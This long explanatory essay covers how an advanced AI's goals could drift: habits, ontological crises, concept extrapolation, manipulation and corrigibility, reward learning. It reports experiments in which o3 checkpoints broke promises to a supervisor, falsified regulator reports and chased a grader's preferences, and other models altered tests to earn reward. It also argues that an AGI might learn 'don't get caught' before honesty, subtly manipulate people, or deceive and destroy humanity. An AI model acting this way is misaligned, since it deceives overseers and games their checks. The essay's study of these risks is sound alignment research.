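The prediction that a lifelong learner's actions will stop depending on their original rewards has moderate support in rodents, under conditions that researchers can't yet specify well. In people, only a weaker version has good support, in which a practiced response comes to mind first and people sometimes act on it when they are tired, distracted or in a hurry. The evidence that more practice makes people knowingly keep working for something worthless is poor. It consists mainly of Tricomi's small study, which several teams failed to replicate, and mixed results from the smartphone game.

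These experiments lasted at most ten days, so they provide little evidence about habits that form over months or years. The diary study suggests that weeks or months would be a better timescale for people, but it relied on participants' own reports of how automatic an action felt. Repetitions alone don't seem to be enough, since the three-day group in Amsterdam pressed buttons over 11,000 times on average and remained as flexible as the one-day group. If habits need practice spread over many days, an AGI that repeated an action 11,000 times in an hour might not form a habit, though engineers could choose a learning rule that counts every repetition equally.

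A habit can persist for a time after its reward has gone. People notice about six or seven slips of action a week, according to research that Wood and colleagues cite, and smokers in British pubs reported starting to light cigarettes after smoking there was banned. Most such slips end as soon as the person notices. Moving to a new place can also break a habit. Students who transferred to another university and had a similar place to exercise kept exercising regardless of their intentions, but if the setting changed, only those with strong intentions continued.

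A brain-like AGI that had time to check its actions against its goals would probably catch most of its habits, as people do. The riskier cases are actions it has to take quickly and routines whose drawbacks are too small to prompt a check. If its designers had given it a rule that strengthens repeated actions, those could persist for years in an unchanging environment, whatever its drives.

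## How goals change meaning as the world model grows

A system's goals can change even when every stored value stays the same. A learned desire gives value to a concept in the world model, which keeps growing. If learning changes what that concept covers, the system starts to seek something different, even without any reward or credit assignment.

Learning a fact is different from changing a concept. When the traveler found out that Uganda's capital is Kampala, she changed her destination but not her idea of a capital. She had been wrong about which city fit that idea. A man who wants to be a good father may think at first that this means keeping his son safe, and ten years later that it means letting him take risks. He may have learned a fact about what helps children, or his idea of a good father may have changed. Probably both happened, and he couldn't easily say how much of each.

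Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called the severe form of this problem an ontological crisis. It occurs when an agent replaces its ontology, the model it uses to describe the world, and its goal has no clear meaning in the new one. He imagines a machine that must keep a room at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. The machine then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms aren't basic objects and might not appear at all.

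### Splitting, merging, abandonment and conflicting signs

Sometimes one concept splits into several. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* describes a hypothetical person who values warmth and has always thought the heat of a chili pepper and the heat of a fire were the same thing. When she learns that they are physically quite different, she has to work out whether she values both.

Concepts can also merge. Suppose a man admires an anonymous author and dislikes a colleague, then discovers that the colleague is the author. He valued one concept positively and the other negatively, and now both apply to the same person.

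A learner may abandon a concept altogether. A woman who has spent her life trying to please God may stop believing that God exists. Her desire could still be strong, but nothing in her world model would satisfy it.

In other cases the concept survives, but signs of it that usually occur together no longer do in a new situation. For most of history, a dying person's heart, lungs and brain all stopped at about the same time, so nobody had to decide which mattered most for being alive. Then doctors began using ventilators, and a heart could keep beating after the brain had permanently stopped working. Under the old concept, the same patient could be classified as either alive or dead. People often respond to such a case by splitting the concept, but until they do, it isn't clear what someone who values life should want.

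### Translating an old goal into a new model

De Blanc assumes that the agent's goal is a utility function U, which assigns a number to each state in its old model. The new model contains different states, so U can't rate them. He therefore looks for a mapping φ (phi) from the new states back to the old ones. For each new state, φ gives a set of weights on the old states that add up to 1. The new utility function is U∘φ, which means applying φ first and then U. Written out, it is:

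U_new(s) = Σ φ(o | s) × U(o)

Here s is a new state, the sum covers every old state o, and φ(o | s) is the weight φ gives to o when the agent is in s. The mapping goes from new states to old ones because only the old states have values.

Suppose a machine divides rooms into "lit", which it values at 1, and "dark", which it values at 0. It then learns to tell bright, dim and dark rooms apart. Bright rooms map to "lit" and dark rooms to "dark", but a dim room could map partly to each.

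| New state | Utility if dim is 0.6 "lit" | Utility if dim is 0.2 "lit" |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | 1 | 1 |
| Dim | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Dark | 0 | 0 |
| Even chance of bright or dark | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The machine is in a dim room with a faulty switch. Pressing the switch will make the room bright or dark with equal probability. If the weight is 0.6, the machine leaves the switch alone, because 0.6 is more than 0.5, the expected value of pressing it. If the weight is 0.2, it presses the switch. The values of "lit" and "dark" are the same in both cases, so the difference in behavior comes entirely from how the machine translates one new concept.

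De Blanc wants these weights to depend on how the two models work and not on what anyone has called their states. He adds a second mapping, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones, although it needn't be an exact inverse. A good pair of mappings lets each model imitate the other. For example, the agent should be able to predict the effect of an action in the new model by translating its state into the old model, applying the action there and translating the result back. Both models should also predict the same sensor readings. He chooses the pair that makes this total as small as possible:

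Σₓ [D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. Tˣ is a table of probabilities for where action x leads from each state, and A is a table of what the sensors will show in each state. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one set of probabilities approximates another. (In the paper's own formula, the last two terms have an extra factor that makes the tables the wrong size to multiply, but de Blanc's description in words gives A₀φ and A₁φ⁻¹.)

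He tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and whose goal is to stand at the right end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. A simple search program found several solutions, and the best from ten runs matched the ends of the old corridor to those of the new one. It split the new middle position almost evenly between the two old middle positions, with weights of 0.503 and 0.496. The agent's new utility was therefore 1 at the right end and 0 everywhere else, as most people would expect.

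The same mapping would have preserved a different goal less exactly. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second position from the left, the mapping would give a utility of 1 to the second of the five positions and about 0.5 to the middle one, which the agent had never singled out as a goal.

### What the translation leaves out

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It works only for models that have finitely many states and share the same sensors and actions, and it takes too much computation for large models. In an online discussion, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader thought it was premature to look for a specific algorithm because choosing an ontology raises so many hard philosophical questions. Another asked why de Blanc had used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives a different answer if the two distributions are swapped. This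 asymmetry matters less here because the formula makes each comparison in both directions, so the total is the same whichever model came first. But the paper doesn't explain why this measure is the right one.

A more basic problem is that the method chooses φ without considering what made the old states valuable. Suppose a machine values having someone in the room, then learns that some visitors are lifelike robots. If the robots move and talk just as people do, the best mapping will map both to "someone", and the machine will value them equally. Whether this is a mistake depends on why the programmers wanted the machine to value company, and neither the old world model nor the new one contains their reasons.

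The method also can't score a new state higher than the best old one, because every new utility is a weighted average of old ones. If a medical machine valued "healthy" at 1 and "sick" at 0, it could never give more than 1 to a newly discovered form of much better health.

Arbital recommends a similar default as a matter of principle. If heat turns out to consist of moving particles, someone who valued heat should value the moving particles in the same way, rather than conclude that the universe contains no warmth. The essay calls this "rescuing" the utility function. But it concedes that an agent that stops caring about heat is just as consistent as one that cares about moving particles. A very rational machine might therefore still abandon a goal that its programmers expected it to translate into new terms.

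A brain-like AGI wouldn't have a hand-written utility function, and it wouldn't calculate φ unless engineers added that step. Its critic would still have to rate dim rooms. If the critic is a neural network, a new concept that shares many features with a valued one will probably start with a similar value, much as someone who loves two species of cat will probably like a third. The weight of 0.6 or 0.2 would then depend on which features the network had happened to learn.

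### Why "human flourishing" seems safer than it is

Suppose programmers found the concept of human flourishing in an AGI's world model and gave it a very high valence. Byrnes argues in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* that this wouldn't be a stable goal, because the concept would keep changing as the AGI learned. At some point the AGI would consider an action that fits some parts of the concept well and others badly. His example is persuading an unhappy religious fundamentalist to give up their faith, which might make them happier but might also go against their deepest wishes.

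People can usually decide such cases by thinking about the person from several angles and noticing how each possibility makes them feel. Byrnes points out that "flourishing" is largely another word for "good". When someone asks whether a strange future counts as human flourishing, they are mostly asking whether it seems good to them, and their own drives help determine the answer. So the concept seems to extend reliably to any situation. He calls this an illusion, because the reliability comes from the person's drives and the concept contributes little.

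A machine with other drives couldn't consult them in this way. It would have learned which situations people call flourishing, and it would have to extend the pattern by some other means. Byrnes suggests several things that might happen, depending on the code:

- The AGI might form a preference more or less at random.
- It might dislike every option that fits the concept imperfectly, and do nothing until other systems outcompete it.
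- It might replace its confused concept with better ones that start at neutral valence, and so become indifferent to what it used to want.

The last possibility is the clearest example of values drifting while the drives stay the same. An AGI might stop thinking in terms of flourishing and start thinking about nerve cells, hormones and social networks, which it has no reason to care about. If it were still learning values from reward, the new concepts would gain value from whatever its reward function favored. The solar-cell AGI would come to value concepts about people to the extent that those concepts helped it make solar cells.

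However, a new concept can gain value from an old one before it has any reward history, as the unfamiliar video game enemy did. An AGI that still used the concept of flourishing, and understood nerve cells as part of what makes people flourish, would have a reason to protect them. It would become completely indifferent only if it dropped the old concept without connecting it to the new ones.

A reader objected that language models already do what Byrnes thinks a machine couldn't. Claude Opus can reason in detail about somewhat unfamiliar moral situations, using intuitions from human writing and its later training. Byrnes anticipates this objection and replies that even bizarre futures aren't really new to a language model, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. A truly new situation would be more like an ancient Egyptian encountering the modern world.

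The reader doubted that humans do well by that standard either. An ancient Egyptian would notice that we have stopped worshipping the sun god Ra, and might think our morality had gone badly wrong. We think it has improved, but we would think so whether or not it had. Byrnes answered that he might have been thinking about the illusion wrongly and was still considering the point.

Language models show that a machine can learn from text how people extend moral concepts, which weakens any claim that understanding those concepts requires human drives. Their success is much weaker evidence about what a brain-like AGI would want, because a system can predict what people would call flourishing without valuing it.

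Programmers might try to solve this by making the AGI value whatever people would judge to be good. The AGI could then extend the concept by predicting human judgments, without needing human drives. But people's judgments can change, and an AGI that talks to people would help change them. It would need to know which ways of influencing people are acceptable, and Byrnes doubts that the concepts for this would keep their meaning as the world model grows, either.

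### Is manipulation a confused idea?

In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (May 2026), Byrnes argues that the ideas of helping people, not manipulating them, and corrigibility depend on an intuitive picture of free will in which a person's desires have no earlier cause. Corrigibility here means, roughly, a machine's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off.

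If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, people trace the action to Bob's will and say Bob manipulated Ahmed. If Ahmed presses the button for his own reasons, they trace it to Ahmed and stop there. But Ahmed's reasons also have causes, including his biology, his circumstances and what other people have told him. The better an AGI could predict how each remark would change what Ahmed wants, the less sense it would make to divide its remarks into those that respect his will and those that bypass it.

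Byrnes fears that an AGI's desire not to manipulate people would stop restraining it, even though the AGI still valued avoiding manipulation. Suppose an AGI wants to follow social norms and avoid manipulation, but also wants to make paperclips. It might gradually shift people's norms in favor of paperclips while regarding everything it said as helpful advice. He thinks people already do something like this, since those who get good at changing other people's minds tend to call it inspiration or leadership.

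Byrnes looked for a better definition and didn't find one. A machine could compare what a person wants now with what they would have wanted if it had done nothing, but by that definition, telling someone a true and important fact could count as manipulation. Alternatively, programmers could make the machine indifferent to what people end up wanting. Byrnes thinks this would make it a bad teacher, because explaining something difficult requires caring whether the listener understands, and what people believe affects what they want.

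Some of Byrnes's readers thought he had given up too soon. One pointed out that engineers already have a scientific concept of wanting that doesn't require an uncaused will. A thermostat "wants" a room at 20 degrees in the sense that it acts to reduce the difference between that temperature and the actual one. Another reader defined a common kind of manipulation without mentioning free will: A tells H something false, H predictably forms a wrong belief, and H acts on it in a way that serves A. Byrnes agreed that precise concepts can overlap with the muddled ones, but doubted that they capture the whole difference between good and bad influence. True statements that someone has chosen for their effect are harder cases than lies.

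A third reader argued that any general intelligence must already contain some natural form of non-manipulation. To solve a large problem, a mind works on smaller ones, and the part working on a smaller problem mustn't take over the whole mind for its own purposes. Byrnes replied that people manage this by keeping the larger goal in the back of their minds, and he thinks this teaches us little about how a machine should treat people. The reader admitted that the argument leaves open what this natural form would be.

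The most practical reply was that a perfect definition may be unnecessary. People could tell an instruction-following AI to avoid anything they would regard as manipulation and to report borderline cases for them to decide. This would work in many ordinary cases. It is less convincing for a machine that also has strong goals of its own, because the machine could influence which cases people regard as borderline.

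Byrnes acknowledges that humans are some evidence against his fear, since many people believe that their choices have physical causes and still try not to manipulate their friends. He compares the intuitive picture we have of people to the illusion that the moon follows you as you walk at night. Someone at NASA who sees this illusion can still plan a flight to the moon by using physics and ignoring the illusion. Byrnes expects a sophisticated AGI to ignore its intuitive picture of people in the same way when it makes plans about them, and its concept of manipulation would be part of that picture.

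### Teaching a machine to notice the ambiguity

Stuart Armstrong has proposed a more direct approach, concept extrapolation, to deal with "model splintering", his term for cases in which concepts that worked in one model break down in another. In his proposal, a machine should notice that its training fits more than one version of a goal, identify the versions, and then either ask people which they meant or act cautiously.

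The standard test uses the video game CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent learned to reach a coin that was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often missed it and ran skillfully to the right end. During training, "get the coin" and "go right" had led to the same rewards. Placing the coin randomly in some training levels made the problem less common, but this solution requires someone to know in advance which signs might stop occurring together.

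Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on 100,000 *CoinRun* levels with the coin at the right end, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. Their own system, ACE, also received images from 50 of the new environments, without any reward. It compared these with its training and produced two candidate goals, which corresponded to getting the coin and going right.

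| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right at random, sometimes jumping | 55.5% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.1% |
| ACE, pursuing the average of both goals | 65.4% |
| ACE, after a person chose the right goal | 71.7% |

The random agent is the best comparison, because anything that keeps moving right will often hit the coin by accident. The standard agent beat the random agent by less than 4 percentage points, and the best version of ACE beat it by about 16. The only information the person had given that version was a choice between two pictures. It turned back for coins it had passed, while the standard agent kept jumping against the right wall.

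Armstrong and colleagues describe the CoinRun problem as solved, but even their best agent missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. The algorithm is also proprietary, which makes it hard for others to examine. And the game is an unusually easy case, because it had only two plausible goals and a person could recognize each in a picture. It isn't obvious what picture an AGI could show someone to find out which version of "flourishing" they meant. Still, the experiment shows that a machine can detect this kind of ambiguity without receiving any new reward, and an AGI that did so could at least stop and ask.

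### Concepts that might survive

Some concepts are less fragile than manipulation. People went on valuing tables and chairs after physicists discovered that furniture is mostly empty space. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that our values aren't about the lowest level of description, so they can survive a radical change in what we know about that level. By this reasoning, a machine that valued comfortable chairs would probably still value them after learning quantum mechanics.

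*Natural Latents* (2025) makes a related idea precise. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain its observations. It is natural if it accounts for all the information that separate parts of the world carry about each other, and if an observer can still work it out when some of those parts are missing. The temperature of a gas is an example. You can work it out from any large enough sample, and once you know it, one sample tells you almost nothing more about another. The paper shows that these two conditions are necessary and sufficient to guarantee that a concept in one model has an equivalent in another, provided that both models predict the same observations.

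If "person" or "suffering" came close to meeting these conditions, a machine that learned better theories would still have some version of the concept. However, the guarantee is only that the concept can be translated in principle. The machine would still have to find the matching concept in its new model, and the value attached to the old concept would have to transfer to the new one.

Byrnes calls this line of research "not obviously doomed", but he knows of no concept that meets all his requirements. The concept would have to stay clear in every future that the AGI could bring about, be safe for a powerful machine to pursue single-mindedly, and help to protect society from other dangerous AGIs. *Ontology identification* considers a machine that makes diamonds, a goal chosen because it seems so easy to define. A definition in terms of carbon atoms could still fail once the machine learned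 nuclear physics and began to represent atoms differently. Even a definition that held wouldn't make the goal safe, because the result would be a powerful machine that cared only about diamonds.

Byrnes also argues that an AGI could use new technology to create a world where different concepts are natural. "Parent" is fairly clear today because the same two people usually supply the genes and raise the child. In a society that grew children from the edited genes of fifty people, the concept might not be useful.

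Researchers disagree about how bad the resulting failures would be. Some expect a machine whose concepts had shifted to deceive people and eventually wipe them out in pursuit of something bizarre. Others expect it to go wrong gradually, make philosophical mistakes, or produce a future that is good but much worse than it could have been. Byrnes leans toward the first view, partly because he thinks most everyday moral concepts are too confused to survive a better understanding of the world, though he admits he has no crisp argument for this. He also warns that philosophical mistakes can be serious, as was the belief that slavery is acceptable.

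### When people's concepts change

De Blanc notes that people face ontological crises too, and suggests finding out how they deal with them. As a small example, a man who has always thought of pigs as food might read about how well they learn and remember, and start to think of them as animals like his dog. He has received no new reward, and bacon tastes as good as before, but he may now feel uneasy about eating it.

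His unease would fit the idea that a thing takes on some of the value of its category. That could happen in a machine with any drives, but human drives would also affect the result. Because he enjoys bacon, he has a motive to decide that pigs are nothing like dogs, and a machine without that conflict might accept the new classification more easily.

Losing a religious faith is a larger change, though it still leaves much of the world model intact. The woman who stopped believing in God would still see other people and everyday objects much as before. A machine that replaced its whole model of people with a model of nerve cells would have far fewer of its old concepts left to rely on.

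Values that depend entirely on the concept of God should disappear when a believer abandons it. But concepts such as charity and forgiveness may have acquired value of their own, as means do when they turn into ends, in which case she would still value them. We couldn't tell from her behavior alone whether this had happened, because her social drives, and perhaps her religious relatives, could keep rewarding the old values. A machine that abandoned a central concept might keep the related values for a while, but it would need a continuing source of reward to maintain the ones it kept testing.

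## What happens when the learning of desires continues, slows or stops

Engineers could slow or stop the process that updates a brain-like AGI's desires, or block it in certain situations, while the AGI kept learning about the world. Each choice would affect its goals differently.

*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* considers whether an AGI that stopped updating its desires would become less capable. Byrnes thinks it might to some extent, because habits depend on these updates, although planning doesn't. If an AGI needed some updates to work well, he thinks engineers could probably keep the resulting desires too weak to override the ones that matter for safety.

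### If updating never stops

With enough experience, temporal difference learning should make the value function match the reward function closely, including any parts the programmers got wrong. The likely result is specification gaming, or scoring well on the reward function in ways the programmers did not intend. For example, if human praise is part of the reward function, an AGI could score higher by kidnapping people's families and demanding praise. In the extreme case, called wireheading, a system takes control of its own reward signal.

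Suppose the solar-cell AGI gets its reward from an instrument that measures efficiency but reads too high when warm. At first the AGI values better cells because they produce high readings. Then it happens to test a cell in a warm room and gets an unusually large reward. After a few more warm days, it wants warm rooms as well as good cells. The programmers would call this desire a mistake, but it is correct by the learning rule because warm rooms really do bring more reward, so further experience won't remove it.

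The AGI would have to encounter a flaw before the flaw could shape its desires in this way, just as people get addicted to cocaine by using it. But over a long life, the AGI would have many chances to do so. If it had a 1 in 500 chance of encountering the flaw each week, it would have about a 65 percent chance of encountering it within ten years. An AGI that already wanted high readings might also look for ways to raise them.

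People are a counterexample, since they update their desires all their lives and mostly don't game their drives to this extent. Byrnes argues both sides of a similar point in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. The optimistic argument is that normal people wouldn't force others into machines that produce endless pleasure. The pessimistic argument is that this is true in the short term, but human progress tends toward gaming the drives in the long run. Human bodies also set limits that a machine might lack. Someone who has eaten enough candy stops wanting more, whereas a reward function for efficiency readings might have no such limit.

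One advantage of endless updating, according to Byrnes, is that it makes the machine's goals easier to predict. Programmers can read the reward function and ask which strategies would score well on it. They would still miss strategies that depend on technology nobody has invented, much as a chess player can't predict the next move of Stockfish, a very strong chess program.

### Reward-seeking in language models

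If longer training on reward brings a learner's goals closer to whatever earns reward, the effect should appear in artificial learners, which have no human drives. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for it in four copies of OpenAI's language model o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run. The run aimed to improve the model's abilities, used an automated grader to score its answers, and included no safety training.

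A model that wants to please the grader and a model that wants to help users behave identically as long as the grader rewards helpful answers. To separate them, the researchers changed what the models believed. They trained copies of each model on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers. One copy read that the grader preferred list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, while users preferred ordinary loops. Another copy read the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies programming tasks and calculated:

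grader gap = rate(grader wants comprehensions, users want loops) − rate(grader wants loops, users want comprehensions)

Each rate is the share of answers that used comprehensions. A positive gap means the model followed the grader's preference. The documents had to give two parties opposing preferences, because a model that read about only one party's preference often inferred that others shared it. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favored comprehensions. It inferred that the leadership must support the law, and started using comprehensions.

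The researchers compared the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law, using three features of programming style and 14 sets of tasks. On average, the gap in favor of the grader over each of the other parties grew from early to late training. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the model hadn't just become more responsive to anyone's wishes. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

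A further experiment tested honesty instead of programming style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a particular file-editing tool, but it couldn't finish its task without that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
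| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In each case the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership. The late model usually kept its promise when it believed the grader wanted honesty, so an honesty test under that belief would have made it look trustworthy. The researchers found the same pattern in a task where the model could falsify reports to a regulator. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the work, describes a user asking a late model for a random odd number. A stray block of data suggested that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

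A flawed reward seems to strengthen the effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained two other models on programming tasks in which they could earn reward by altering the tests that checked their work, and both learned to do so. Højmark and colleagues found that the average grader gap for comprehensions was 86 percentage points in one of these models, compared with 33 in the original version. In the other, it rose less, from 2 to 15.

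These results come from one training run of one model family, plus the two cheating models, and mostly from short programming tasks. The researchers checked whether the increase arose because later versions of o3 had absorbed the documents better, along with several other explanations, and found that none adequately accounted for it. A more basic limit is that the method measures what a model's behavior depends on, and a model might please the grader only as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to itself. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that some motivations close to reward-seeking are at least about as plausible as reward-seeking itself. Despite these limits, the experiments suggest that ordinary training can make a learner's concept of reward affect what it does, although having the concept doesn't automatically make it want reward.

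### Why training might favor reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, asks why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait spread. A related paper, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), uses the Price equation, which biologists developed to describe natural selection. In its simplest form, the equation is:

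Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

The variable z is 1 for a plan that has the trait and 0 for a plan that doesn't, so z̄ is the share of plans with the trait, and Δz̄ is the change in that share. The weight w is how strongly training reinforces a plan, and w̄ is its average. The covariance Cov(w, z) is positive if plans with the trait tend to get more reinforcement.

Suppose 10 percent of a machine's plans involve flattering its supervisor, and these plans have a weight of 1.1 while all the others have a weight of 1. After one round of training, the share of flattering plans rises to 10.9 percent. If training continues at the same weights, this small advantage raises the share to about 93 percent after 50 rounds.

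Continued training can spread traits that merely accompany success, as well as traits that produce it. In a small simulation, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* kept the reward function the same and varied how closely a trait was correlated with the quality of an action. The reward function didn't include the trait, but the trait spread if it tended to accompany good actions and declined if it tended to accompany bad ones.

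*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to suggest that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Training reinforces a specialized trick only on the kind of task it suits, whereas "find out what earns reward here and do it" can succeed on almost any task. In the model, even a very rare tendency to reason about reward came to dominate if the training was varied enough. A brain-like AGI that worked for years in the real world would have extremely varied experience. But we can't infer from a toy model how much variety a real system would need, or whether some other general strategy would spread first.

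### Can a language model stand in for a brain-like AGI?

Neither a model like o3 nor a brain-like AGI needs human drives, and reward changes the behavior of both. The experiments on o3 therefore support the idea that reward-seeking can grow under drives quite unlike ours. They are weaker evidence about how soon or how strongly this would happen in a brain-like AGI.

Language models first learn by imitating a huge amount of human writing, which includes many descriptions of people who cheat to get a better score. They probably have a concept of a grader before reinforcement learning starts. A brain-like AGI would have to form the concept of its reward signal from its own experience or study, so reward-seeking might develop later. But it would lack whatever restraint language models get from imitating people.

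Brain-like AGI and language models may also store the results of training differently. Byrnes thinks desire and behavior are clearly distinct in a brain-like AGI, which has a separate value function, but hard to tell apart in a language model when training adjusts its behavior directly. A late version of o3 that breaks a promise may have something like a desire for the grader's approval, or it may have a set of learned responses to signs of grading. It also learned over one training run rather than years of continuous learning, so the experiment can't show where endless updating would lead.

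### If updating stops

If updating brings desires too close to a flawed reward function, programmers might stop it after a while. Engineers often stop training ordinary neural networks early because a network tends to learn general patterns first and memorize accidental details of its data later. The alignment researcher John Wentworth has described a similar hope that what people want is simpler to learn than the exact process that produces the reward.

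In *Perils*, Byrnes doubts that the intended goal is simpler than the unintended one. "Don't mislead people" and "don't get caught misleading people" both require a model of what other people believe. He expects the AGI to learn "don't get caught" first, just as he expects it to value coming across as honest before it values honesty. If so, the AGI would have the wrong desire from the beginning, and stopping the learning early would preserve it.

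A reader of *Perils* suggested that an AGI might instead mislead people because it wants something else and has worked out that deception would help. Byrnes thinks both reasons are possible, just as someone may avoid stubbing her toe because it hurts or because she is training for a marathon. Stopping the updates wouldn't prevent deception that comes from planning, since the AGI would go on learning about people and making better plans.

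Stopping also makes the result depend on the order of experience, which researchers call path-dependence. Suppose two copies of an AGI each ask a supervisor for permission 40 times. Asking brings a reward of 1 on 20 occasions, when the supervisor is patient, and 0 on the other 20, when the supervisor is irritable. One copy has all the patient days first and the other has them last. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a starting value of 0, the copies end up with these values for asking permission:

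| Order of experience | Value after 20 requests | Value after 40 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Patient days first | 0.88 | 0.11 |
| Irritable days first | 0 | 0.88 |

If the programmers stop the updates at this point, one copy will still like asking permission and the other will hardly care, although both have had the same experiences in total. If the updates continue and patient and irritable days alternate, the difference between the copies will fall to about 0.01 after 40 more requests, with both values near 0.5.

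In this example, the latest experiences matter most. Early experiences can matter more through other mechanisms, such as blocking, which favors the first concept that predicts a reward well. An early success can also lead a learner to repeat the same behavior. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* uses a simulation to study how a model's starting point shapes the outcome of reinforcement learning. It describes a similar effect, "rich-get-richer dynamics", in which a behavior that is common at the start has more chances to earn reward and so becomes more common still.

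Byrnes calls path-dependence a minor problem because people could still make some guesses about what a machine would want, even if that depended on chance details of its training. He considers concept extrapolation the major problem because, if the updates stopped, the stored values would stay fixed while the concepts they refer to kept changing.

One of Byrnes's readers saw path-dependence as an opportunity, because people could treat the reward function as a starting point and then teach the AGI by talking to it, much as they raise a child. Byrnes agreed that both the reward function and the training environment matter, but thought that no environment could make up for a bad enough reward function. He also pointed out that the AGI would eventually work in the real world, where it would keep learning from events its programmers couldn't control. Careful early lessons would last only if something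 protected them from later experience, and that protection would also preserve any bad lessons.

### If updating slows

When an AGI's learning slows, its desires may seem fixed, but enough new experience could still change them. With a constant learning rate of 0.01, about 69 disappointing experiences are enough to halve a value. If the learning rate is instead 1 divided by the number of experiences so far, the value is an average of everything that has happened. After 1,000 good experiences, it would then take another 1,000 disappointing ones to halve the value.

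A learning rate that falls fast enough can fix a desire in place. If the rate starts at 0.01 and halves every 100 experiences, then after 300 experiences no amount of further experience can move a value more than about 22 percent of the way to a new level. Whether an AGI's desires will stop changing depends on how the learning rate falls and how much new experience the AGI gets, so a slowdown alone doesn't show that they will stop.

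Learning can also slow down without anyone intending it. In loss of plasticity, a neural network becomes less able to learn from new data as its training goes on. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare and colleagues trained standard networks on long series of tasks. The networks gradually got worse at learning new tasks until they did no better than a shallow network. Repeatedly resetting a small share of the least-used units to random values prevented this.

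Loss of plasticity would preserve an AGI's early desires only if the old values also survived. A network that learns new things badly can still change, and it may lose some of what it knew without learning anything useful in its place. Its value function could then become less accurate instead of staying stable.

The effect of losing plasticity also depends on which part of the AGI loses it. If the critic lost plasticity while the world model kept learning, the result would resemble deliberately stopping the learning of desires, with old values attached to changing concepts. If the world model lost plasticity too, concepts would change less, but the AGI would become bad at its job. Engineers who wanted the AGI to keep learning throughout its life would have to prevent loss of plasticity in the world model, and they might well use the same remedy in the critic. Loss of plasticity is therefore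 a poor reason to expect stable goals, whatever the AGI's drives are.

Different desires can also change at different speeds in the same machine. One reader objected that the terms "under-sculpting" and "over-sculpting" suggest a safe amount in between, when a system could have both problems at once. For example, the solar-cell AGI might learn to exploit its measuring instrument, which it uses every day, while keeping an outdated desire about a factory it never visits.

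### If only some updates are blocked

Programmers could also let most desires change and protect a few. *Perils* gives human compassion as a possible natural example, and introduces it with a thought experiment in which an all-powerful being called Omega offers Byrnes a button. Pressing it will spare 100,000 people HIV, but will put a speck of dust in the eye of an alien too far away for him ever to meet. He presses it. Each day the offer gets worse, until Omega proposes to destroy a planet of billions of happy aliens in exchange for a bubble tea for Byrnes's spouse. Byrnes would refuse, even though nobody would ever find out.

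Byrnes compares this with an AGI that gets a negative reward only when someone catches it breaking a rule. It gets away with something small and earns a reward, then tries something slightly worse. Since breaking rules in secret keeps earning it rewards, it learns that doing so is good. He wants to explain why a person wouldn't learn the same lesson from Omega's early offers.

Part of his answer is that the human reward function responds to thoughts. Thinking about the suffering aliens feels bad, so a person has a reason not to press the button even if nobody would find out. For this to work, the brain has to recognize when a thought is about someone who can suffer. In his account, innate detectors of faces and voices train a learned circuit to recognize thoughts about people. When the detectors find no one, the circuit stops learning but keeps working, so it can respond to the thought of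 an absent friend or even a faceless alien.

The pause in learning matters because the innate detectors don't detect a face when someone thinks about a friend. If the circuit kept learning, each such thought would count as a false alarm and weaken its response. With a learning rate of 0.05, the response would fall to about 8 percent of its original strength after 50 thoughts. Compassion for people who aren't in the room would fade, and harming them for gain would become easier.

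This could explain how concern for absent people survives, but nobody has confirmed that the brain contains such a circuit. The explanation is also incomplete, because people's concern for others changes in ways that don't depend on who is present. In the *Notes*, Byrnes says that someone who thinks of bees as little machines may start to care about them after reading a blog post or because their friends do. People also shut out the suffering of someone right in front of them when sympathy would be unpleasant.

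Another open question is how often compassion needs correcting. Arguing the pessimistic case, Byrnes points out that people can go badly wrong without social contact, or when they have unchecked power over others. Arguing the optimistic case, he cites Lee Kuan Yew, who governed Singapore for decades and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. He adds that if people do need occasional correction, engineers might find the cause and adjust it in a machine. Lee's example can't settle the question, because he is only one case, and he had plenty of social contact and less than absolute power.

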